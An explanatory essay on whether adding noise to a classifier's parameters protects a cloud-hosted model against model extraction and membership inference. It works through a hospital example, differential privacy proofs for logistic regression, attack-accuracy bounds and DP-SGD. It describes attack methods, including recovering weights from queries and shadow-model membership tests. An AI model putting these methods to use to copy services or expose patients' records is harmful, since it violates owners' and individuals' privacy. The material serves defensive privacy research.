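# Whether adding noise to a classifier's parameters protects it against model extraction and membership inference in the cloud

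## Hosted classifiers, their attackers and the places where noise can be added

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort loan applicants into likely payers and likely defaulters. Lenders, hospitals and other organisations train classifiers on records about people, and many put the finished model on a cloud server where customers pay to use it. Two attacks threaten such a service. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a given person's record was in the training data. In model extraction, an attacker uses the service's answers to copy the model. Parameter noise is one proposed defence against both, in which the owner adds random numbers to the model's parameters, the values it learns in training and uses to compute its answers.

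A hospital might have records of 5,000 people it has treated for cancer and want to predict which survivors will develop heart disease. Each record holds age, blood pressure, some routine blood values and a label, "heart disease" or "no heart disease". Given a new record, the classifier computes a score for each label, say 0.83 and 0.17, and predicts the label with the higher score. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, has one parameter (or weight) for each measurement, plus a constant. It multiplies each measurement by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A neural network passes the record through several layers of such arithmetic and may have millions of parameters.

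Training is the search for good parameters. The program computes scores for a batch of records and measures the error with a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. For example, a score of 0.83 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.19, and a score of 0.17 gives a loss of 1.77. The program then uses the gradient to shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. Every record in the training data influences the final parameters, some more than others.

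According to *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* (Qayyum, Ijaz and colleagues, 2020), small organisations rent hardware from Google, Amazon or Microsoft because the hardware needed for heavy training is expensive. Suppose the hospital trains its model on a rented server, leaves it there and charges other clinics for each query. The clean model is the model as trained, and the served model is the version that answers the clinics after the hospital has added noise.

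### Three kinds of access

An attacker with black-box access sees only answers to queries. Anyone who signs up as a customer can send a record of their choosing and get back the scores, or perhaps only the label. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared the commercial services of the time, and Amazon and Google offered only black-box access. Queries were cheap, with Google's minimum price at $0.50 per 1,000, or $50 for 100,000.

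White-box access means seeing the parameters themselves. The owner may publish them or let customers download them, as the company BigML did in 2016. A customer with the file can run the model on their own computer as often as they like, without being billed or having their queries logged. But if the hospital adds noise to the parameters before publishing them, its customers never see the clean ones.

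A thief who breaks into the server and takes the parameter file also gets white-box access. If the hospital erased the clean parameters after adding noise, the thief gets the same noisy parameters as a paying customer who downloads them; otherwise the thief can take the clean ones, and the noise gives no protection. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) leaves such break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity, where the remedies are encryption and access control.

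### Membership inference

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defines the attack for someone who can only query the model. The attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data.

Learning that a patient's record was used to train the cancer hospital's model is enough to do harm. A life insurer might have an applicant's blood tests from a routine check-up but not know about any cancer. If the insurer can establish that the same record helped to train a model built only on cancer patients, it learns the diagnosis. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network*, also use a cancer dataset to illustrate the danger. The problem is older than hosted classifiers. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential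 Privacy*, describe how a statistical technique developed for forensic DNA mixtures could determine whether a person was in a genetic study of a disease, using only the gene-variant frequencies the study had published.

Membership inference works because models often behave differently on records they were trained on. Models that overfit, performing clearly better on their training records than on new ones, are the most vulnerable. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) identifies overfitting as a sufficient condition for vulnerability in popular learning algorithms. Hospitals are at particular risk because models trained on small patient cohorts often memorise a good deal of their data, as *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out.

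*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that most membership inference attacks compute a number for the target record, usually one related to the loss, and compare it with a threshold. The simplest version uses the same threshold for every record and guesses "member" whenever the loss is below it. Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models", imitations of the target model whose training data the attacker chose and therefore knows. They then trained another model on the shadow models' outputs to learn how scores on members differ from scores on non-members.

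A single loss threshold can mistake an easy record for a training record, because a model may give an easy record a low loss without having seen it. The likelihood ratio attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by judging each record separately. The attacker trains some shadow models with the target record and some without it, fits a bell curve to the record's losses in each group, and checks which curve better explains the real model's loss on that record.

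Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, accept that membership can expose a confidential attribute, or a confidential setting such as an addiction programme, but judge the danger weak under realistic conditions. They argue that unless the training data cover a whole population, somebody outside the data may match everything the attacker knows about the target, so the target can plausibly deny having been included. If the data cover everyone, membership is already known. They also say a convincing attack must work against a model that does not overfit and is good enough to deploy, wrongly identify very few people as members, and cost less than training the model. These demands are reasonable, but deniability is weaker against an insurer who holds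 the same lab report that was used in training, because two people will seldom share a dozen blood values to the decimal.

### Model extraction

Tramèr and colleagues define extraction as an attempt by someone with black-box access to learn a model that closely approximates or matches the target. This definition covers both recovering the parameters and copying the behaviour.

Logistic regression shows how easy recovering the parameters can be. If the classifier returns the score $p$ for a record with measurements $x_1, \dots, x_d$, then

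$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta .$$

The attacker chose the measurements and knows $p$, so each query gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights and the constant $\beta$. With $d+1$ random queries, there are as many equations as unknowns. If the hospital's records have 20 measurements, 21 queries are almost certainly enough to recover the weights and the constant.

For neural networks the attacker's goal has to be restated, because different parameters can produce exactly the same answers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, explain why this is true of a common type of network, which sets negative intermediate values to zero. The answers stay the same if everything going into a unit is doubled and everything coming out is halved, or if the units within a layer are reordered. Queries alone therefore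 cannot identify the owner's parameters, and the most an attacker can hope for is a functionally equivalent model, one that agrees with the target on every possible input.

Copying the behaviour is usually easier. The attacker sends many records, collects the answers and trains a substitute on them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers use earlier answers to choose more informative queries, so that they need fewer. Jagielski and colleagues divide this goal further into fidelity, which means giving the same answers as the target, mistakes included, and task accuracy, which means giving correct answers whether or not the target does. A rival clinic that wants to stop paying for queries needs only task accuracy. Somebody preparing a further attack on the hospital's model wants fidelity, because flaws found in the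 copy should then also exist in the original.

Model extraction may be a first step towards the patients' data. An extracted copy gives the attacker white-box access to a model close to the target, and the attacker can use that access for membership inference.

Extraction also differs from stealing the parameter file. To steal the file, an attacker has to defeat the server's security, and then has the exact parameters, whether or not they contain noise. An extractor uses only the access that customers are allowed, so encrypting the disk will not stop them.

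### Where the noise goes

Noise can be added at five points between the raw records and the answer a clinic receives. Jarin and Eshete (2021) compare all five in *DP-UTIL*.

| Place | When | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before training | Adds noise to each record and trains on the blurred records |
| Training objective | During training | Adds a random term to the loss that training minimises |
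| Gradients | During training | Adds noise to the direction of each training step |
| Parameters | After training | Adds noise to the finished parameters |
| Answers | At each query | Leaves the parameters alone and adds noise to the scores or labels |

The fourth method adds noise to the trained parameters. Privacy researchers call this "output perturbation" because the parameters are the output of training, but the name is easy to confuse with answer noise. The hospital can apply parameter noise to a model it already has, while the first three methods require retraining. Parameter noise can also remain when the model is published, unlike answer noise, which anyone who downloads the parameters can avoid by computing the answers themselves.

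The owner can draw parameter noise once or keep drawing it. Suppose one of the hospital's weights is 0.80.

- **Fixed noise:** the hospital draws +0.05 once, stores 0.85, and answers every query with 0.85.
- **Fresh noise:** the hospital answers the first query with 0.85, the second with 0.72 and the third with 0.81.

A clinic that sends the same record twice gets identical scores under fixed noise and usually different ones under fresh noise, though some designs draw fresh noise for each group of queries rather than for each query. The hospital can delete the clean parameters if the noise is fixed, but with fresh noise it has to keep them accessible to the server, where a thief may find them, because every new draw starts from them.

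### Differential privacy

Blurring the parameters may make membership inference harder, but it comes with no guarantee until someone proves how much one patient's record can still show through. Differential privacy is the standard form for such a guarantee. It applies to a randomised procedure $M$, here the whole business of training the classifier and adding the noise. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record, which may mean adding or removing a record or, in another version, replacing one. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025), in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, call $M$ $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible results,

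$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Epsilon limits how much the two probabilities can differ. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including one patient's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and at $\varepsilon = 5$ it is 148, which is a weak guarantee. Delta is a small allowance for failure, usually far below one divided by the number of records. $S$ can be the set of all parameter values that would lead the insurer to conclude that this patient is a member, so the inequality limits how much more often any membership test can come out positive for a member than for a non-member. This limit holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or other knowledge.

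To achieve a given epsilon, the owner has to scale the noise to the sensitivity, which is the most the computed result can change when one record changes.

The guarantee does not cover everything a patient might want to keep private. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study that finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise as a result, but differential privacy does not count this as a leak, because the premium would have risen even if the smoker had not taken part. Likewise, the hospital's model may reveal that some blood value predicts heart disease, and differential privacy does not stop others from applying that finding to patients with that value.

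One property matters a great deal for parameter noise. Nothing that anyone computes from a differentially private result weakens its guarantee, provided the computation does not go back to the training data. The proof of this post-processing rule takes two lines. Let $g$ be any function of the result, and let $\tilde S$ be the set of results that $g$ sends into $S$. Then

$$\Pr[g(M(D)) \in S] = \Pr[M(D) \in \tilde S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in \tilde S] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[g(M(D')) \in S] + \delta .$$

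If $g$ itself involves chance, it amounts to a random choice among fixed functions, and the inequality survives the averaging.

Suppose the hospital adds enough fixed noise to make its stored parameters differentially private. The service computes every answer from those parameters alone, so the privacy guarantee is the same after a million queries as after one, and it still holds if the file is published. If the service instead adds fresh noise for each query, it goes back each time to the clean parameters, which depend on the patients' records and have no guarantee of their own, so the privacy losses accumulate. Under the simplest rule that Fioretto and colleagues give, the epsilons add up, so two releases with an epsilon of 0.5 each together guarantee only an epsilon of 1.

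### Measuring the attacks and the cost to users

The most common measure of membership inference is attack accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the test records are members and half are not. Random guessing scores 50%. Another measure, the attacker's advantage, is the share of members the attacker correctly flags (the true positive rate) minus the share of non-members the attacker wrongly flags (the false positive rate). It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. On a balanced test, accuracy equals one half plus half the advantage, so either measure can be calculated from the other.

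Carlini and colleagues object that both measures are averages. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first can expose a person. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, for example the share of members correctly identified when only 0.1% of non-members are wrongly labelled as members. An attack can have respectable accuracy but identify no members at such a low false positive rate, as the simple loss threshold did in their tests.

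Jebreel and colleagues want to go further and take account of how rare members are. If a share $p$ of the people under suspicion are members, the share of accusations that are correct is

$$\frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose the insurer tests 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, with an attack that catches half of the members and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 500 members and 450 others. The attack accuracy is 72.5%, yet nearly half of the accusations are false. Carlini and colleagues prefer to leave $p$ out because an outsider often does not know it. The low false positive rate does much of the same work, since when members are rare it is the false alarms that swamp the true ones.

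For extraction, the main measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the served model. The copy is compared with the noisy version of the model because that is what the attacker can observe. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested, since a copy could agree with the served model on realistic patients but disagree on combinations of blood values that no patient has. Tramèr and colleagues measure agreement both on records that resemble the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model accepts.

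The harm to legitimate users is the drop in accuracy from the clean model to the served one, measured on records not used in training. A defence can score perfectly against both attacks by returning random labels, so attack results mean little unless this drop is reported with them.

NIST's taxonomy classes membership inference as an attack on the privacy of data and extraction as an attack on the privacy of the model, so parameter noise has to meet two separate requirements. Against membership inference, it has to hide the difference that one patient out of 5,000 makes to the parameters. Against extraction, it has to keep the answers from revealing the model, while leaving them good enough for clinics to pay for. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other. Suppose the hospital's noised parameters satisfy differential privacy with a small epsilon. A rival could still extract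 a perfect copy of the served model, although the patients would keep their full guarantee under the post-processing rule.

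## Linear classifiers: a proved limit on membership inference

For logistic regression and similar classifiers, the hospital can calculate how much fixed noise makes its stored parameters differentially private. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) gives the method and the proof. The hospital trains the classifier, calculates the sensitivity of the trained weights, and adds a single random draw scaled to that sensitivity. The resulting epsilon caps the accuracy of every membership inference attack, including attacks not yet invented.

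### What the method requires

Let $w$ be the list of weights, $x_i$ the measurements of patient $i$, and $y_i$ the label, coded as $+1$ for heart disease and $-1$ for none. The constant in logistic regression can count as one more weight, attached to a measurement that is the same for everybody. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$J(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i\, w\cdot x_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

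The first part is the average loss over the $n$ records. For logistic regression, $\ell(z) = \ln(1+e^{-z})$, which is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. The second part is regularisation, a penalty on the length $\|w\|$ of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Many practitioners already use it to reduce overfitting. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the weights more strongly towards zero.

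The proof requires a convex loss, one that never curves downwards, with a slope no steeper than 1. The logistic loss qualifies, since its slope always lies between $-1$ and 0. The proof also requires $\lambda > 0$ and each patient's vector of measurements to have length at most 1, so the hospital must rescale its blood pressures and blood values before training.

Chaudhuri and colleagues then add a noise vector $b$ whose probability density is proportional to $e^{-\frac{n\lambda\varepsilon}{2}\|b\|}$. The density is the same in every direction and falls exponentially with the vector's length. With $d$ weights, the average length is $2d/(n\lambda\varepsilon)$, so the noise shrinks with more records ($n$), stronger regularisation ($\lambda$) or a weaker privacy guarantee (larger $\varepsilon$).

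### How far one record can move the weights

Suppose the hospital replaces one patient's record $(x, y)$ with another, $(x', y')$. Let $J$ and $J'$ be the training objectives before and after the replacement, and let $w$ and $w'$ be the weights that minimise them. The sensitivity is the greatest possible distance between $w$ and $w'$.

Because of the penalty, $J$ curves upwards in every direction at least as strongly as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ does. This property is called strong convexity, and it implies that

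$$\big(\nabla J(w') - \nabla J(w)\big)\cdot(w'-w) \ \ge\ \lambda\|w'-w\|^2 ,$$

where $\nabla J$ is the gradient of $J$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla J(w) = 0$ and $\nabla J'(w') = 0$. The first bracket is therefore just $\nabla J(w')$, which equals $\nabla J(w') - \nabla J'(w')$. The two objectives share the penalty and $n-1$ records, and everything they share cancels:

$$\nabla J(w') - \nabla J'(w') = \frac{1}{n}\Big(y\,\ell'(y\,w'\cdot x)\,x - y'\,\ell'(y'\,w'\cdot x')\,x'\Big).$$

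Each of the two terms in the bracket has a length of at most 1, because the slope $\ell'$ is at most 1 in size and so is the length of the measurements. The whole expression is therefore no longer than $2/n$. The left side of the strong convexity inequality can then be no larger than $\frac{2}{n}\|w'-w\|$, and dividing both sides by $\lambda\|w'-w\|$ gives

$$\|w'-w\| \le \frac{2}{n\lambda}.$$

The two datasets can produce the same published weights only if their noise vectors differ by $w'-w$, so the lengths of those vectors differ by at most $2/(n\lambda)$. A length difference of that size changes the noise density by a factor of at most $e^{\frac{n\lambda\varepsilon}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{n\lambda}} = e^{\varepsilon}$, so the published weights satisfy the definition of differential privacy with $\delta = 0$.

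The derivation requires $J$ to be bowl-shaped, with a single minimum. A deep network's loss has many separate minima, and changing one record might make training end at a distant one, so the argument does not hold for deep networks.

### From epsilon to a cap on the attacker

Let $S$ again be the set of weight vectors that would lead the insurer to answer "member". The weights land in $S$ with a probability equal to the true positive rate if the patient's record was used, and to the false positive rate if another record took its place. Differential privacy gives one inequality for $S$ and another for its complement, the weights that trigger "non-member":

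$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad 1-\text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\text{TPR}) + \delta .$$

Adding the two and solving for the attacker's advantage gives $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR} \le (e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, a bound that Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, proved. For a record that is a member with probability one half, this means that

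$$\text{accuracy} \ \le\ 1 - \frac{1-\delta}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

The bound holds even for an attacker who knows every training record but one and has narrowed that one down to two candidates.

| Epsilon (with delta = 0) | Highest possible attack accuracy | Most members an attacker can identify while wrongly accusing 0.1% of non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.16% |
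| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% |

The last column comes from the first inequality alone, which *That which we call private* (2019) applies to membership inference. At an epsilon of 1 or less, an attacker who avoids labelling non-members as members can identify almost no members. At an epsilon of 5, the accuracy cap gives almost no protection, but the other cap still limits the attacker somewhat.

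Earlier caps were looser, as Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) recount in *Bounding Membership Inference*. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* limited the advantage to $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, which exceeds 1 at an epsilon of 1 and so sets no limit there. *That which we call private* lowered the accuracy cap at that epsilon to 81.6%, and Humphries and colleagues lowered it to 73.1%. Thudi and colleagues show that the newest formula is essentially the best anyone can derive from epsilon alone.

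Before an attack, the probability that a particular person was in the training data is seldom one half. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that, whatever that probability is, seeing the model can multiply the odds of membership by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ when $\delta = 0$. If one applicant in ten was in the training data, the odds before the attack are 1 to 9. At an epsilon of 1 they can rise to about 2.7 to 9, so the insurer can be at most about 23% sure that a particular applicant was a member.

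Under the post-processing rule, if the noise is drawn once and kept fixed, the same cap applies whether an attacker makes unlimited queries or steals the model file, because the answers and the file both depend only on the noisy weights. Farokhi and Kaafar (2020) make the same point in terms of information in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, where they show that the answers cannot reveal more about membership than the parameters do. The cap holds against a thief only if the hospital has erased both the clean weights and its record of the noise, since subtracting the noise from the stolen weights would restore the clean ones.

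### A worked example

Suppose five hospitals pool their patients and train on $n = 25{,}000$ records, aiming for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. If they accept a delta above zero, they can use Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve for each weight separately. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, give the standard formula for its standard deviation:

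$$\sigma = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)} .$$

With these values, $\sigma$ is 9.7 times the sensitivity. The length of Gaussian noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the length of Chaudhuri and colleagues' noise grows in proportion to the number of weights. At this delta, Gaussian noise is shorter for more than about 23 weights. Liu and colleagues propose another noise shape, which they recommend over Gaussian noise at the same delta for 14 or more weights.

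For a patient whose scaled measurements have a length of 1, the noise shifts the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, regardless of the number of weights. A score of 0.83 without noise corresponds to log-odds of 1.59.

| | $\lambda = 0.0001$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, $2/(n\lambda)$ | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Noise per weight (standard deviation) | 7.8 | 0.078 |
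| Score of 0.83 after a typical downward shift | 0.002 | 0.82 |
| Score of 0.83 after a typical upward shift | 0.9999 | 0.84 |
| Chance that the predicted label changes | 42% | practically none |

The noise largely determines the diagnosis when regularisation is weak, but a clinic would hardly notice it when regularisation is strong. Because the noise is drawn only once, the scores of patients with similar measurements all shift in the same direction, and a clinic cannot average the error away by repeating the query. A single hospital with 5,000 records would need five times as much noise, or 0.39 per weight at $\lambda = 0.01$, and the score of 0.83 would typically move to about 0.77 or 0.88.

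### What the regularisation costs

The stronger penalty that makes the noise harmless in the right-hand column also makes the classifier less accurate, even without noise. Chaudhuri and colleagues trained logistic regression on US census records of about 45,000 people to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. Without noise, the error was 16.5% at $\lambda = 0.0001$ and 23.2% at $\lambda = 0.01$. Predicting "no" for everyone gives an error of about 25%, so the stronger penalty removed roughly four fifths of the model's improvement over that baseline. The penalty did less damage on a dataset of network connections, where the classifier had to spot attacks. There the error rose from 0.2% at $\lambda = 0.00001$ to 3.3% at $\lambda = 0.01$, while predicting "no attack" every time gave an error of about 19%.

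Rescaling makes the problem worse. If a patient has 20 measurements of equal size, rescaling the vector of measurements to length 1 makes each one about 0.22. The classifier then needs large weights to reach a confident score, but the penalty discourages large weights. The shrinkage also matters to a researcher who wants to use the weights to estimate how much each measurement contributes to the risk. Such regularisation biases the estimates towards zero, as *Optimal Debiased Inference on Privatized Data via Indirect Estimation and Parametric Bootstrap* (2025) notes of a related method.

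When privacy is not a concern, theory favours a $\lambda$ of around $1/\sqrt{n}$, but in practice people often choose something closer to $1/n$, according to *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). For the hospitals' 25,000 records, these values are 0.006 and 0.00004. If $\lambda = 1/n$, the sensitivity is 2 for a dataset of any size, so collecting more data does not reduce the noise. If $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the sensitivity is $2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.013 here, and it keeps falling as the dataset grows. The method therefore suits large datasets whose owners can accept more regularisation than usual.

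### How pessimistic the cap is

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the general formula limits attack accuracy in the worked example to 62.2%, but the true limit is much lower. In *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022) calculate how well any test could tell two Gaussian distributions apart, without going through epsilon. In the example, the attacker must distinguish two Gaussians of equal width whose centres are at most about a tenth of a standard deviation apart, and the best possible test would be right at most 52.1% of the time. Mahloujifar and colleagues report a similar gap for noise added during training. At an epsilon of 4, they limit the attacker's advantage to about 0.36, compared with about 0.97 when the limit is derived from epsilon.

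If the hospitals wanted only to keep attack accuracy below 62.2%, they could add about a sixth of the noise, or 1.3 per weight instead of 7.8 at $\lambda = 0.0001$. But an attacker who wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members could then identify up to 0.7% of members, compared with 0.14% under the full noise.

### Noise in the training objective

Chaudhuri and colleagues also proposed an alternative, which they preferred. The hospital draws a random vector $b$ before training, adds the term $\frac{1}{n}b\cdot w$ to $J(w)$, and publishes the exact minimiser without further noise. The random term slightly tilts the bowl-shaped graph of $J(w)$, which moves its lowest point.

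Objective noise, which tilts the loss function, tends to do less damage because its effect depends on the data. Where the records firmly determine a combination of weights, the loss rises steeply around its minimum, and the tilt barely moves that minimum. The minimum moves furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat and a change makes little difference to the predictions. Parameter noise is equally large in every direction. The proofs reflect this difference. For logistic regression at $\lambda = 0.01$, the bound on the extra training loss is about 13 times smaller for objective noise than for parameter noise, and the advantage grows as $\lambda$ falls. These are upper bounds rather than actual losses, but objective noise was also usually more accurate in the experiments.

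Later work has made the comparison less one-sided. In *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025) studied problems in which the number of weights is comparable to the number of records, as in genetics. For both logistic regression and a form of linear regression, they found that at many privacy levels the better method depends on the ratio of weights to records.

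A simplified case of linear regression with almost no regularisation shows why. Let $r$ be the number of weights per record and $\nu$ the size of the noise. Parameter noise adds $\nu^2$ to the average squared error of the weights, whatever $r$ is. When there are more records than weights, objective noise adds $\frac{r^2}{(1-r)^3}\nu^2$. This is about $0.014\,\nu^2$ with ten records per weight, but $810\,\nu^2$ with ten records for every nine weights, because the data then barely constrain some combinations of weights. These figures do not settle which method is better, since the two need different values of $\nu$ for the same privacy, but the error from objective noise can grow quickly as $r$ approaches 1. For 25,000 patients with 20 measurements each, $r$ is below 0.001 and the older preference for objective noise should hold.

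*Privacy-Accuracy Trade-offs in High-Dimensional LASSO under Perturbation Mechanisms* (2026) finds a similarly conditional result for the LASSO, a regression method whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. On an average-case measure of leakage, objective noise can leak less when replacing one record leaves the set of non-zero weights stable. The paper also finds cases where increasing the objective noise does not steadily improve privacy. The guarantees of Chaudhuri and colleagues do not cover the LASSO, because its penalty is not strongly convex.

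Objective noise also has a practical weakness, because its proof assumes that the hospital publishes the exact minimum, and real training programs stop a little short of it. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) explains that existing repairs typically add more noise, at release or throughout training, and looks for a way to avoid this. With parameter noise, the hospital only needs to increase the sensitivity. If the gradient has length $g$ when training stops, strong convexity guarantees that the weights are within $g/\lambda$ of the minimum, so the hospital can add $2g/\lambda$ to the sensitivity. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a gradient length of one millionth, the sensitivity in the example rises from 0.008 to 0.0082.

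### When the premises fail

A hospital can add noise to a classifier it trained years ago, but the guarantee applies only if that training met the conditions of the proof. The easiest mistake is failing to scale the inputs. If a patient's vector of measurements can have a length of up to $R$, the sensitivity is $2R/(n\lambda)$. A single raw blood pressure of 140 makes $R$ at least 140, so noise calibrated for $R = 1$ provides practically no guarantee.

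The hospital can enforce the limit by shortening any record that is too long, as Dwork and colleagues point out. It should scale measurements by a fixed medical range rather than by values from its own patients. If it divides every blood pressure by the highest one in the dataset, a single patient can change everyone's scaled values, and the proof does not cover that case. The limit applies only to training records. A clinic's query can be of any length without harming privacy, although the noise in its answer grows with that length.

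Choosing $\lambda$ also leaks information. Owners usually train with several values and keep the one that gives the fewest mistakes on held-out records, so the published model depends on those records in a way the noise does not hide. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ on public data from a similar population. Failing that, the owner can split the records into equal parts, train a private model with a different $\lambda$ on each part except the last, and use the last part to choose a model at random, strongly favouring those that make few mistakes. With five candidate values, each model is trained on a sixth of the records and needs six times the noise. The census dataset, with 45,000 people, was too small for Chaudhuri and colleagues to try this method.

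The proved guarantee also covers only one record, which Chaudhuri and colleagues treat as one person. A patient who visited the hospital ten times may have ten records, and replacing all of them can move the weights ten times as far. Under the general rule, an epsilon of 0.5 per record becomes 5 per patient, which raises the cap on attack accuracy from 62.2% to 99.3%. The direct calculation for Gaussian noise gives a smaller rise, from 52.1% to 69.7%. The hospital can avoid the problem by keeping one record per patient, or by multiplying the sensitivity by the largest number of records any patient has.

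Other people's records can also help reveal whether someone was in the training data. Humphries and colleagues consider a city with several hospitals, only one of which supplied the training data. If its patients differ from those elsewhere, an attacker may infer from the model what the training patients have in common and then check whether the target resembles them. The cap no longer applies, because it assumes that members and non-members come from the same population. When Humphries and colleagues split real datasets into two dissimilar clusters and trained neural networks on one of them, standard attacks could separate members from non-members perfectly despite differentially private training. They stress that differential privacy has not failed, since it limits only how much a patient's own record adds to what an attacker can learn. A cancer patient could still be exposed to an insurer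 that can recognise the kind of person the hospital treats.

The cap on attack accuracy applies only to a single noisy version of the weights. If the hospitals add new noise to the same clean weights every month and publish the result, an attacker can cancel part of the noise by averaging the versions. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that $T$ Gaussian releases are no more revealing than one release with $\sqrt{T}$ times the sensitivity, even if the owner designs each release based on earlier ones. In the example, the cap rises from 52.1% for one release to 57.1% after twelve monthly releases and 69.7% after 100. A service that draws fresh noise for every query could exceed 100 releases within minutes.

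## Deep networks: attempts to prove the same limit

The proof for logistic regression does not carry over to deep networks, whose training objectives have many minima. Researchers know of no generally useful limit on how far one patient's record can move a deep network's weights. Without one, the hospital cannot calculate how much noise a finished network needs. It can instead add noise during training, which comes with a proof, or accept a different kind of guarantee based on how much the weights vary in practice. A method called DP-Weights adds noise after training and is meant to give the original guarantee, but its proof has a serious gap.

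### Why one record can matter so much

Suppose a toy model has a single weight $w$, and record $i$ has the loss $(w^2-1)^2 + c_i w$, where $c_i$ is $+1$ for some records and $-1$ for the rest. The average loss is

$$J(w) = (w^2-1)^2 + t\,w ,$$

where $t$ is the average of the $c_i$. The graph of $J$ has two valleys, one near $w=-1$ and one near $w=1$. If training starts at $w=0$ and goes downhill, it ends near $-1$ when $t$ is positive and near $+1$ when $t$ is negative. With 25,001 records, the positive ones may outnumber the negative ones by a single record. Replacing one positive record with a negative one then moves the trained weight by about 2. The same could happen with a million and one records, so more data do not reduce the sensitivity. The linear proof fails here because $J$ curves downwards around $w=0$.

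Another difficulty with real networks is that two of them can give the same output for every query even when their weights are far apart. Noise added to the parameters must still be large enough to mask that difference in weights.

Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, note that computing sensitivity exactly is generally intractable, and that no tight bound was yet known for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network on small batches of records. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, still call the worst case intractable for non-convex models.

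The hospital could shrink any weight vector longer than some length $r$ back to length $r$, so that no record could move the weights by more than $2r$. But at the epsilon of 0.5 and delta of 0.00001 used for the five hospitals, the noise needed for the guarantee would make the network useless, because its standard deviation on each weight would be about 19 times the length of the whole weight vector.

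### Noise at every training step

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, avoids the problem by limiting each training step separately. For every record in a batch, the program computes the gradient $g_i$ of that record's loss. If the gradient is longer than a chosen limit $C$, the program shortens it to length $C$, which is called clipping. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise $z$, and takes a step:

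$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + z\right).$$

Here $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most $C$, whatever the shape of the loss, so the hospital knows how much noise the step needs.

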